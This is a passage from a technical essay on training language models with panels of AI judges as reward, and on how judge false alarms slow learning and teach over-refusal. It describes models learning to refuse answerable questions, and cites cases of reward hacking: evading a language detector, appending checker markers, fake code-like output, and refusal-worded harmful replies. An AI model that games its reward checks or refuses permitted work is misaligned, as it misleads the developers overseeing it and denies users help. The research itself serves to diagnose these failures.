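The slowdown gets worse late in training. Once nearly every response complies, a perfect panel gives a violating response the only 0 in its group, and the update penalizes it heavily. The imperfect panel also gives a 0 to 40% of compliant responses, so 0s are common and the update penalizes the violation much less. When 99% of responses comply, the average gap in groups of eight is 2.6 with perfect judges and 0.9 with this panel. According to the theory, ten times as many updates eventually cut the remaining violations to about a hundredth if there are no false alarms, but only to about a tenth if there are any.

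### Groups in which no good response passes

The formula J/σ describes an average over many groups. A single group has perhaps eight responses, and it contributes nothing if they all fail. With pass rate q and group size G, the probability of this is

$$(1-q)^G$$

False alarms lower q. If a share c of responses comply, perfect judges reward all the compliant responses, while ten independent judges, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, reward only a share 0.599c of responses. The table shows how often a group contains no rewarded compliant response.

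| Compliant responses | Group of 8, perfect judges | Group of 8, ten judges at 5% | Group of 16, perfect judges | Group of 16, ten judges at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 5.8% | 0.002% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 10.0% | 27.3% | 1.0% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 61.0% | 18.5% | 37.2% |
| 5% | 66.3% | 78.4% | 44.0% | 61.5% |

Larger groups help but require generating more responses. On a prompt where one response in ten complies, the developer would need groups of 14 under the imperfect panel to match groups of 8 under perfect judges.

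If the judges never missed a violation, none of these groups would produce an update. When judges do miss violations, some of these groups produce updates that reinforce them. Suppose again that 10% of responses comply, that the rest each break one constraint, and that β is 20%. Only 22% of groups then have no rewarded response, but in another 39% the only rewarded responses are violations. Because J is positive, updates from the remaining groups outweigh the harmful ones on average, but it takes many groups for that average to show.

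Silent groups can nearly stop training even when every verdict is correct. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, which contains grade-school arithmetic problems. In one run with groups of four answers, all four failed in 55% of groups and all four passed in another 14.5%, which were equally uninformative. Over seven runs, accuracy rose only from 25.5% to 28.4%. With groups of eight and the same number of updates, it reached 81.7%, although larger groups require generating more answers.

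Nie and colleagues also prove that when prompts differ in difficulty, a calculation from the average pass rate underestimates the share of silent groups. With groups of two and an average pass rate of 32.5%, the formula predicts that 56% of groups will be silent. The actual share was 90%, because the model failed 57.5% of the problems every time and solved 22.5% every time. A developer measuring wasted data should therefore count the silent groups directly.

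They also tried setting the advantage to +1 for every pass and −1 for every fail, so that groups whose responses all pass or all fail still contribute to training. This raised accuracy with groups of four to 73.8%, but their verdicts were correct. If a panel with many false alarms wrongly failed a whole group, the same change would give every compliant response in it an advantage of −1, whereas ordinary GRPO would ignore the group.

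False alarms may also be most common where good responses are already rare. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without a reference answer rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If 10% of answers to a hard prompt are correct, a 49% false-alarm rate raises the share of eight-answer groups without a rewarded correct answer from 43% to 66%. They also report that a checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight answers. Shared difficulty may explain part of this correlation, but correlated errors leave more groups without a rewarded correct answer than independent errors would.

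The best evidence on naturally occurring false alarms comes from mathematics. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong and found that 38.5% were correct. (The checker's α is a different quantity, the share of correct answers that it rejects.) Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for 50% of prompts, compared with 35% when two larger language models marked the same answers.

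Xu and colleagues then trained a small model to re-examine the rejected answers. With this second check in the reward, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.5% on four benchmarks, compared with 51.8% without it. Nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, which they had built from answers that are hard to check. On the other three, the average rose by only 0.2 points. They had also chosen training questions on which the checker wrongly rejected correct answers, so the second check would probably help less with a typical training set.

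### When slower learning becomes worse learning

The claim that noisy judges lead to the same final accuracy holds only if training is unlimited. In practice, developers stop when the budget runs out, so slower learning leaves the model less accurate, as in the code experiment of Rad and colleagues.

A second limit comes from the KL penalty, which many developers add to the training objective to stop training from changing the model too much. The penalty grows as the model's responses become less like those of its starting version. The reward pulls the model towards compliance with a force proportional to J/σ, while the penalty pulls it back. Training settles where the two balance, so a weaker reward signal leaves the model closer to where it started. If the penalty is strong, the total improvement is roughly proportional to J/σ. A model that starts with half its responses compliant would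 then gain about half as much under the ten-judge panel as under perfect judges, however long it trained.

In a similar result, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that random errors strictly lower final accuracy under a KL penalty. The experiments used Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by σ, so errors shrink the average update by exactly J. The researchers flipped correct verdicts at random and tested five models on GSM8K or on MATH, a set of competition problems.

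| Model and test | No errors | α = 20%, β = 10% (J = 0.7) | α = 40%, β = 30% (J = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

At J = 0.3, one model lost 0.2 points and another lost 27, so J alone can't predict how much a particular model will lose. Gupta and Joshi note that these runs left out ratio clipping, a common limit on how far one update can change the model. In a short comparison, restoring it raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points, so part of the loss may come from the training set-up.

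Models also differed in another study that they cite, which used PPO and flipped every verdict on a random share of questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the benchmark MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Random errors and systematic ones

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of a judge's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. Misses that the model can learn to trigger may stop progress or destroy the model's ability, sometimes even when they are rare at first. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The studies also differ too much in models and budgets to compare their effect sizes directly.

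Even when errors are random, their effect on learning depends on how they are distributed. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, with a reward equal to the share of unit tests passed. With correct verdicts, the best score on held-out problems was 0.900. It was 0.891 when they reversed every verdict in a randomly chosen 10% of groups, 0.864 when they reversed all the verdicts on 10% of individual responses, and 0.854 when they reversed 10% of test results one by one. The last two figures come from only two runs each.

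Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses its update. If this happens to one group in ten, the average update still points the right way and keeps 80% of its size. Errors on single responses are more harmful because they scramble the ranking within a group. Independent false alarms from a panel of judges are errors of this kind. A judge that wrongly fails every response to a prompt gives them all the same reward, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

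*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied systematic errors by adding rules to an otherwise perfect checker of decimal arithmetic. One version marked correct answers wrong if they contained a common piece of mathematical formatting. The model first learned to drop the formatting, then improved almost as much as it did with correct verdicts.

An extreme version rejected every answer written in English. At the start, α was close to 100% and J was close to zero, so the theory of random errors predicts that training would stall. Instead, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to repeat English words in a way that caused errors in the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay. Gupta and Joshi report a milder case from another study, in which a model learned to append the answer-box marker that a checker searched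 for.

These models could escape the false alarms because some correct answers still earned the reward. Egashira and colleagues note that if a checker fails every answer in a whole domain, the model has no rewarded answers to learn from, and training there can at best plateau. A privacy judge that fails every mention of a relative's illness would have the same effect on questions that can't be answered without mentioning one.

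Youden's index (J) can also mislead in the other direction. In the same experiments, one checker passed any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write code-like text with made-up results. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under correct verdicts. J was positive at the start, but the miss rate rose as the model learned to write this way. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change over time, but their theory doesn't predict how training will change them.

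Systematic false alarms also make it possible for the other judges to reverse the signal. Let C be the share of compliant responses that all nine other judges pass, and V the share of wrong-dose responses that they all pass. The panel's index for doses is 0.95C − 0.20V. Random false alarms make C and V equal, which keeps the index positive. The index turns negative if V is more than 4.75 times C, for example if detailed, correct replies trigger false alarms from several judges while short, wrong ones trigger none. Evasive replies that break no constraint can benefit from the same imbalance.

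## How false alarms turn into refusals

Most constraint judges pass a refusal such as "Please ask a pharmacist" because it contains very little to object to. A full answer gives every judge something to examine, and any of them can raise a false alarm. Under the any-fail rule, a model can therefore get a higher reward by refusing requests that it could have answered well.

### Why refusing can pay better than answering

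Suppose each judge fails 5% of good answers and 0.5% of refusals, and the errors are independent. The 0.5% is only an illustration, but any rate well below 5% has a similar effect.

| Judges | Good answers passed | Refusals passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 95.1% |
| 14 | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 90.5% |

With ten judges, the model earns the reward for 60% of its good answers and 95% of its refusals. In a group of seven good answers and one refusal, the refusal's advantage averages +0.66 and each good answer's averages −0.09. These effects are small, and random variation in the verdicts reverses them in many groups, but over many groups they steadily train the model towards refusing.

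Perfect judges would give a good answer and a refusal the same reward, so a panel that looks for violations never gives the model a positive reason to answer. If some of the model's answers do break a constraint, refusing earns more. With perfect judges, a model whose answers comply 90% of the time earns 0.9 on average by answering and 1 by refusing. Over-refusal can therefore occur without false alarms, but false alarms add an incentive to refuse that the model can't remove by writing better answers.

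A judge can even pass a harmful response because it is worded like a refusal. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained Llama-3.1-8B in two runs with the open safety classifier WildGuard as the reward. According to one of their two reference models, harmful text that WildGuard confidently passed became more common in both runs, and the increase was significant in one. Most of the responses behind this increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. The other reference model, however, labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

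### When a topic sets off the alarm

Systematic false alarms have a much stronger effect. Suppose a user asks whether her father can take ibuprofen with his heart medicines, and the privacy judge fails every reply that mentions a relative's illness. The model samples eight responses. Seven discuss the father's condition, because a useful answer has to, and the eighth declines to give medical advice. The privacy judge fails all seven answers, while the refusal almost always passes.

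The group's average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the refusal gets an advantage of +2.65 and each answer gets −0.38. This happens even if the other nine judges are perfect.

False alarms can only turn into refusals if the model sometimes refuses. When all eight responses to such a question are answers, all eight score 0 and the group provides no training signal. A model that refuses 2% of the time on such questions produces at least one refusal in 15% of groups of eight. Each of those groups makes refusing more likely, and at a refusal rate of 10%, 57% of groups contain at least one refusal. Near the end of the process, when seven responses refuse and one answers, the answer is the only response to score 0 and is penalized with an advantage of −2.65.

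Some developers give a refusal a fixed reward instead of sending it through the panel. On a topic like this one, lowering that reward doesn't help in standard GRPO. If the refusal gets 0.5, or even 0.1, and every answer gets 0, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward, and the refusal's advantage is still +2.65.

### The break-even point

When false alarms are random, some answers do earn the reward, and the size of a fixed payment matters. Let c be the share of the model's answers that comply, b the payment for refusing and n the number of judges. If the judges miss no violations, answering pays better as long as

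$$c\,(1-\alpha)^n > b$$

With c = 1, α = 5% and b = 0.5, the left side is 0.513 for 13 judges and 0.488 for 14, so refusing has a higher expected reward than answering once there are 14 judges. If only 80% of the model's answers comply, this happens at ten judges. If all of them comply and α is 1%, answering has the higher expected reward with up to 68 judges.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive how such a comparison enters a GRPO update. Let P be the probability that an answer earns a reward of 1. In a group of G responses, k of which refuse, the expected advantages before division by the standard deviation are

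$$A_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{G-k}{G}\,(b-P), \qquad A_{\text{answer}} = \frac{k}{G}\,(P-b)$$

In every group that contains both kinds of response, training therefore favours, on average, the kind with the higher average reward. Dividing by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, can move the threshold. The threshold stays the same if the reward is exactly 0.5 and P is the same for every prompt, because swapping all passes and fails leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

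The rule did well in their experiments. In one, Qwen2.5-1.5B could answer a grade-school arithmetic problem or say "I don't know". They varied the penalty for wrong answers and, for each setting, divided the expected reward for answering by the reward for abstaining. At a ratio of 0.78 the model all but stopped answering, while at 0.94 it kept answering. Across seven set-ups, including checking programs and logical deductions, no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed.

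Runs slightly below the threshold of 1 sometimes survived because the model got better at the task during training, which raised the average reward for answering. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a lottery that gave rewards at random, with an average matching the real checker's at the start of training. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, five runs with the real checker survived and two were undecided, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

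Random false alarms make the reward depend partly on chance. A model can raise c, its probability of complying, through learning, but it can't raise (1 − α)^n, the probability that none of n independent judges gives a false alarm. With 14 judges that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, even a model that never breaks a constraint earns less than 0.5 on average for answering.

### Twelve verdicts about former capitals

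The best evidence that false alarms teach refusal comes from experiments with factual questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) carried out 814 training runs with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models answered short questions or said "I don't know". The reward was 1 if the grader accepted the answer, 0 if it rejected it, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Each run lasted 120 updates and used 750 training questions, with a fairly strong KL penalty.

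Most of the judges were language models of about the same size as the students. Each received a question and a student's answer, but no reference answer, and returned the probability that the student's answer was correct. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the trained models never learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised the cut-off until the judge accepted only 35% of answers, which for Llama's answers required a probability above 0.98. The judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected the answer.

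Seventeen of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve correctly, but the strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known before, none of which had appeared in training. It refused only 1% of the present-day capitals it had known.

Strictness explains part of this loss. Yue and Vance used a correct answer key but randomly rejected enough right answers to make Llama abstain as often as it did with the judges. Llama then refused about half of the questions about former-state capitals, compared with 2% when they used the answer key alone.

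They then changed the twelve former-state verdicts, out of 750 in total, by hand. For this test they used a more lenient cut-off, at which the judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does, and copied its rejections into a fixed grader. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers (0% to 13% across three runs) and 90% when it rejected them all (79% to 100% across three runs), even though answering was well rewarded on average. The models abstained on only 6–8% of ordinary test questions overall, so neither group of runs looked over-cautious.

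Training with the strict judge hadn't erased Llama's knowledge of the capitals. When Yue and Vance prevented the trained models from producing the words "I don't know", the models correctly answered 94% of the questions about capitals they had refused to answer.

At the strict cut-off, the trained Llama model also refused 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted, depending on the judge. A developer who measures a judge's false-alarm rate on a topic may therefore underestimate how often the trained model will refuse.

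False alarms spread over all topics had a different result. On questions that people had typed into a search engine, the answer key itself rejected 37–39% of right answers because it listed only a few short phrasings. The untrained Llama was right about 61% of the time, so answering earned an average reward of about 0.38, less than the 0.5 for abstaining. After training with this key, Llama abstained on 70% of new questions. In four of six Qwen runs, the trained model answered "I don't know" to every question. These four models had also lost knowledge, since they got only 4% of questions right when forced to answer, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

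Yue and Vance also tried a jury that accepted an answer if at least three of five judges did, but this didn't solve the problem. They again set the cut-offs so that 35% of answers passed. The jury rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the trained models refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the questions about capitals of former states. The judges came from different laboratories but gave low scores to the same answers. With the same individual cut-offs, a rule that rejects an answer when any judge fails it would reject everything this jury rejects, and more.

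### From one factual judge to a panel of safety judges

These experiments show that a few concentrated false alarms can make a model refuse a whole category of questions, even when it can still answer them correctly. They don't show how often this happens with safety judges. The experiments tested only one constraint, whether a short answer was correct. "I don't know" earned a guaranteed reward, and the training was meant to teach the model to use it. With safety judges, a model can refuse a medical question in many ways, and the panel might fail some of them.

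The strongest version of the mechanism also requires false alarms to cluster by topic, and the one search for such clusters in safety judgements found none. Yue and Vance had two untrained models respond to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests from ten categories, and two judges scored the responses. No category's rejection rate for harmless answers exceeded the median by more than 10 percentage points, so they didn't train a model on the task. Ten broad categories could hide a trigger as narrow as the former states, which accounted for only 17 of the 142 training questions about capitals. Most of the other 125 concerned familiar countries.

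No published experiment seems to have varied the number of safety judges under an any-fail rule and measured over-refusal. In the closest experiment, Lee and colleagues changed which judge scored the responses. Their main judge, Jev, returns the probability that a response is harmful. On harmful prompts, the basic reward was 1 minus this probability. In a second version, a language model, gpt-4o-mini, gave a pass-or-fail verdict when Jev's confidence was below 93%. In a third, gpt-4o-mini judged every response to a harmful prompt. All versions also rewarded the model for not refusing harmless and borderline prompts.

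The table shows how often the final models refused the 1,319 difficult but acceptable requests in OR-Bench-Hard, with two training runs for each version.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 28.7% | 17.9% |
| Jev's probability | 25.6%, 15.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% |
| Jev, with uncertain cases sent to gpt-4o-mini | 49.7%, 39.3% | 74.3%, 17.7% |
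| gpt-4o-mini for every response | 29.7%, 31.5% | 19.2%, 15.5% |
| Jev's probability, plus a helpfulness score on other prompts | 42.8%, 22.9% | 70.2%, 26.6% |

Sending uncertain cases to the second judge, gpt-4o-mini, raised over-refusal in both Llama runs. A later check against human labels found that this judge flagged 58.1% of the harmless responses in the uncertain range, so its false alarms are a plausible cause. But over-refusal was lower when gpt-4o-mini scored every response, even though those false alarms were still present. With Qwen, two runs of the same version differed by as much as 57 points. Lee and colleagues also replaced one judge's verdict with the other's and never required a response to pass both. The results are compatible with the mechanism but can't confirm it.

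### Adding a helpfulness judge

The obvious remedy is one more judge that fails needless refusals. It makes two kinds of error of its own. It fails a share α_h of real answers, and it passes a share β_h of needless refusals. If α_i′ is the rate at which judge i fails refusals, and errors are independent, answering pays better when

$$(1-\alpha_h)\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-\alpha_i) \;>\; \beta_h\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-\alpha_i')$$

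With the ten judges from before and α_h = 5%, the condition holds if β_h is below 60%, which even a mediocre helpfulness judge can achieve. At β_h = 20%, good answers receive the reward 57% of the time and needless refusals 19%. The limit on β_h falls to 38% with 20 judges and 9% with 50.

The reply works against random false alarms, but not on topics where the other judges fail most good answers. With ten judges, α_h = 5% and β_h = 20%, refusing still earns more reward wherever the other judges pass fewer than about 20% of good answers. On the question about the father's heart medicines, they pass none. The helpfulness judge fails four fifths of the refusals, which leaves many groups without any reward, but the refusals it passes are still the only responses that earn any. The model therefore still learns to refuse, but about five times more slowly.

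Lowering β_h to zero would stop this, but it wouldn't teach the model to answer, because every response on the topic would score 0.

A low β_h is hardest to achieve where it matters most, because the helpfulness judge has to pass warranted refusals and so must decide for itself whether each request was acceptable. If it is overcautious about the same topics as the privacy judge, it will treat needless refusals on those topics as proper ones. Lee and colleagues found signs of this difficulty. On test items where Jev was uncertain whether a response was a refusal, gpt-4o-mini was right only 27–37% of the time, so they kept Jev for that task.

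A reference answer makes it easier to tell a needless refusal from a correct one. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that respond to text and images, counts needless and templated refusals as reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the reward. Its judge can compare each refusal with a reference response to the same request. Developers have to write or collect these references, and a reference that refuses needlessly would mislead the judge.

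Developers can also reward helpfulness only on prompts they have already labelled harmless. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, mix such prompts into safety training to keep the model from collapsing into refusals. Lee and colleagues did something similar in the last row of the table above. With the helpfulness score, the two Llama runs beat the starting model on general instructions in 59% and 53% of comparisons, up from 23% and 34% without it. However, both runs refused the borderline requests in OR-Bench-Hard more often than the runs without the score.

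### Paying for a safe partial answer

OpenAI changed the reward in a different way for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each response a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response with a serious violation has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A minor or borderline violation reduces the reward without eliminating it. A bare "I can't help with that" is perfectly safe but has a low h, so it gets little reward. A response can get a high h either by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, for example with a clear explanation and safer alternatives.

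This weakens the mechanism in two ways. The refusal no longer earns the full reward, and a mild false alarm removes only part of an answer's reward. If a full answer has h = 1 and a redirection has h = 0.5 and s = 1, answering earns a higher average reward as long as its average safety score is above 0.5.

A systematic false alarm can still push that average below 0.5. Yuan and colleagues expect the model to give indirect help when a direct answer would get a low safety score, which is what they want on dangerous requests. But if the safety score is wrong, the model has the same incentive on an acceptable request. The user would get a page of polite, general advice instead of a flat refusal, and still not learn whether her father can take ibuprofen.

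OpenAI tested safe-completions by training two otherwise matched models, one with the new method and one with its older refusal training, and comparing them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Among responses that a grader labelled safe, the safe-completions model's were more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts. The gains on harmless and ambiguous prompts were small but statistically significant. Safety improved on ambiguous prompts and was similar on the others.

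Human reviewers then compared the two models' responses to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written each response. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, with ties in the rest.

The biggest improvement came on malicious prompts, where some kind of refusal was appropriate, so it is weak evidence about needless refusals. The new method also changed the supervised examples that the model imitated before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the benefit came from multiplying the two scores. And each response received only one safety score, so false alarms could not accumulate over a long list of verdicts.

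### Over-refusal from other causes

Models also over-refuse after training that involves no reward. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, then refused over 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a program.

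Lu and colleagues explain over-refusal as spillover from training on harmful prompts. Harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes change the model's weights in similar directions, so teaching the model to refuse the harmful ones makes it more likely to refuse the harmless ones too. They found that this similarity stayed high throughout fine-tuning. Adding a stage before fine-tuning that taught the model to distinguish the two kinds of prompt reduced over-refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation, since over-refusal also fell when training removed the part of each update that pointed in the direction of refusing.

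Stock phrases in the training examples make refusals spread further to harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned models on refusals with and without the opening apology, keeping the explanation of why the request was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in the test set XSTest when trained on the full refusals, and 71% when trained on the explanations alone. Removing the apology slightly reduced safety, as compliance stayed at 2% on one set of harmful requests but rose from 2% to 6% on another.

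Spillover and false alarms can reinforce each other. A faulty panel can reward refusals only if the model sometimes refuses, and spillover from earlier fine-tuning supplies those occasional refusals. Refusals learned on one topic can also spread to others. Lee and colleagues started from a Llama model that refused 28.7% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts before their judges scored any responses. A developer who tested only the final model would blame the panel for refusals that were there from the start.

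Kim and Kumar attribute some over-refusal to how models reason about safety. They argue that the reasoning often just justifies a decision already made, so the model refuses without working out whether an ambiguous request has a harmless reading. In tests of four open models, they found that the reasoning rarely explores harmful possibilities, but all 1,000 prompts were harmful, so the evidence about over-refusal is indirect.

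Model size matters too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes an early comparison of two models used for safety training, one with 100 billion parameters and one with 501 billion. The data and training recipe were the same. On a preliminary test, the larger model's over-refusal was 48.7% lower, and its pass rate on harmful requests was 3.1% lower. If the recipe included the same judge, its verdicts alone can't have determined how often the model refused. The verdicts may still have contributed, since a more capable model could have written answers that set off fewer false alarms.

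## Deciding when one failure should be enough

A developer can cut false alarms by withholding the reward only when a second judge also objects, but more violations then get through. Engineers and medical statisticians worked out decades ago how to make this trade-off. Their answer depends on whether the judges all check the same constraint or each check a different one.

### Counting alarms

Suppose three judges all check the dose. A k-of-n rule fails a response if at least k of the n judges flag it, so here k can be one, two or three. The any-fail rule, also called "believe the positive", needs one flag, and "believe the negative" needs all three. The table uses the same error rates as before, α = 5% and β = 20%, and assumes independent errors.

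| Rule | Compliant responses failed | Wrong doses passed | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5.0% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Either of two | 9.8% | 4% | 0.86 |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 36% | 0.64 |
| Any of three | 14.3% | 0.8% | 0.85 |
| At least two of three | 0.7% | 10.4% | 0.89 |
| All three | 0.01% | 48.8% | 0.51 |

With two judges, requiring one alarm and requiring both each improve one error rate and worsen the other. Requiring two alarms from three judges improves both rates. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, proved that improving both takes at least three sensors when the sensors are equally good. Tossing a coin whenever two sensors disagree only matches the error rates of a single sensor. In one of their examples, four sensors each detect 95% of targets and raise false alarms 5% of the time. Requiring two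 alarms detects 99.95% of targets and lowers the false-alarm rate to 1.4%.

A rule can assign a pass or a fail to each possible pattern of verdicts instead of just counting alarms, which allows 16 rules for two judges, 256 for three and 65,536 for four. Böttcher and colleagues wrote an algorithm that calculates both error rates for every rule and keeps the efficient ones, meaning those for which no other rule does better on one error rate without doing worse on the other. For two tests that are better than chance, the efficient choices are "either", "both" and one of the single tests.

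For the three COVID-19 antigen tests mentioned earlier, leaving aside the rules that call everyone positive or everyone negative, the algorithm kept four:

| Positive result if | Infections detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens is positive | 68.7% | 0% |
| Siemens is positive, or both Abbott and Innova are | 84.6% | 0.003% |
| Abbott or Siemens is positive | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Any of the three is positive | 97.5% | 1.3% |

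A majority vote isn't on the list. The Siemens test had no false positives in the median estimate, so a positive result from it deserves more weight than one from the other two. To choose among the four rules, someone has to decide how many false positives to accept for each extra infection detected.

The tests can also run in series, stopping as soon as the outcome is certain. Böttcher and colleagues show that this saves tests without changing the error rates. Under the any-fail rule, a panel of ten judges at α = 5% can stop at its first alarm, so it needs 8.0 verdicts on average for a compliant response.

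### What a lone alarm is worth

The choice of rule depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a given pattern of verdicts when the response breaks the constraint, divided by its probability when the response complies. Broemeling (2011) defines this ratio for single tests in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*. For one judge, an alarm has a ratio of (1 − β)/α and a pass has a ratio of β/(1 − α). At α = 5% and β = 20%, an alarm is 16 times as common among violating responses as among compliant ones, and a pass is 0.21 times as common. If the judges' errors are independent, the ratio for a pattern is the product of the individual judges' ratios.

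Let π be the share of responses that break the constraint, C_M the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of a false alarm. Among responses with verdict pattern v, failing them costs less than passing them when

$$\frac{P(v \mid \text{violating})}{P(v \mid \text{compliant})} \;>\; \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

The right-hand side is the threshold. If both errors are equally bad, it is 1 when half the responses break the constraint and 9 when one in ten does.

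Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, trace this use of the test to a 1986 paper by Chair and Varshney. Taking logarithms turns the test into a weighted vote, in which each judge's weight depends on its own error rates. If all the judges are equally accurate, the weights are equal and the best rule is to count alarms.

McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, reached the same result for medical markers without having to specify how much worse one kind of error is than the other. They showed that ranking patients by their probability of disease, given all their results, detects the most cases at every false-positive rate. Similarly, if a developer will accept failing 5% of compliant responses, it can catch the most violations by failing the patterns of verdicts that have the most violations per compliant response. McIntosh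 and Pepe add that ordinary regression on labelled cases can supply the weights for combining the results.

With two dosage judges, one alarm and one pass have a ratio of 16 × 0.21, or 3.4. With three judges, one alarm and two passes have a ratio of 0.7, which means this pattern is more likely with a right dose than a wrong one. At a threshold of 1, a lone alarm should fail the response if there are two judges but not if there are three. If only one response in ten has a wrong dose and the two errors are equally bad, a lone alarm isn't enough even with two judges.

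The same comparison explains why Youden's index peaks at 0.86 with two judges. Under the any-fail rule, the n-th judge changes the outcome only when all the others pass the response, so it changes the index by

$$\beta^{\,n-1}(1-\beta) \;-\; (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\alpha$$

This is positive when the ratio of a lone alarm is above 1. The second judge adds 0.11 and the third subtracts 0.01.

With ten dosage judges, exactly three alarms are 0.08 times as likely for a wrong dose as for a compliant response, while exactly four are 5.7 times as likely. Requiring at least four alarms would fail 0.1% of compliant responses and pass 0.1% of wrong doses. The any-fail rule fails 40.1% of compliant responses. These figures depend heavily on the judges making errors independently, which is unlikely when all ten check the same constraint.

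When judges are lenient, fewer failures should be enough to reject an output. If each of ten judges wrongly fails 1% of good outputs (α) and wrongly passes 70% of bad ones (β), a pass is weak evidence, and a single failure among nine passes is still 1.3 times as likely for a bad output as for a good one. Some language-model judges are lenient in this way. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a majority vote caught only 19.2% of invalid outputs. Rejecting an output when at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of valid outputs. The improvement was limited because the judges shared a tendency to approve.

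When judges have different error rates, their votes should carry different weight. Suppose a program checks the dose with α = 0.1% and β = 20%, alongside two language models with the usual error rates. If only the program objects, the ratio is 35. If only one of the models objects, it is 0.7, but if both models object and the program doesn't, it is 51. At a threshold of 1, the best rule is to fail the response if the program objects or if both models do, much like the second rule for the antigen tests.

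Reducing each judge's output to pass or fail also discards information. When Thomopoulos and colleagues combined the four sensors' raw measurements instead of their yes-or-no decisions, the false-alarm rate fell from 1.4% to 0.1% and detection rose slightly, to 99.98%. If judges return probabilities, a developer can similarly combine those instead of pass-or-fail verdicts.

### When each judge checks something different

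When each judge on a panel checks a different constraint, only the dosage judge checks the dose. If violations of different constraints are unrelated, its alarm keeps a ratio of 16 no matter how many other judges pass the response. Those passes would weaken the evidence of a dosage error if violations tended to occur together, for example in carelessly written replies.

The argument against acting on a lone alarm in a large same-constraint panel therefore doesn't apply here. Instead, each judge's alarm has to clear the threshold by itself:

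$$\frac{1-\beta_j}{\alpha_j} \;>\; \frac{1-\pi_j}{\pi_j}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_{M,j}}$$

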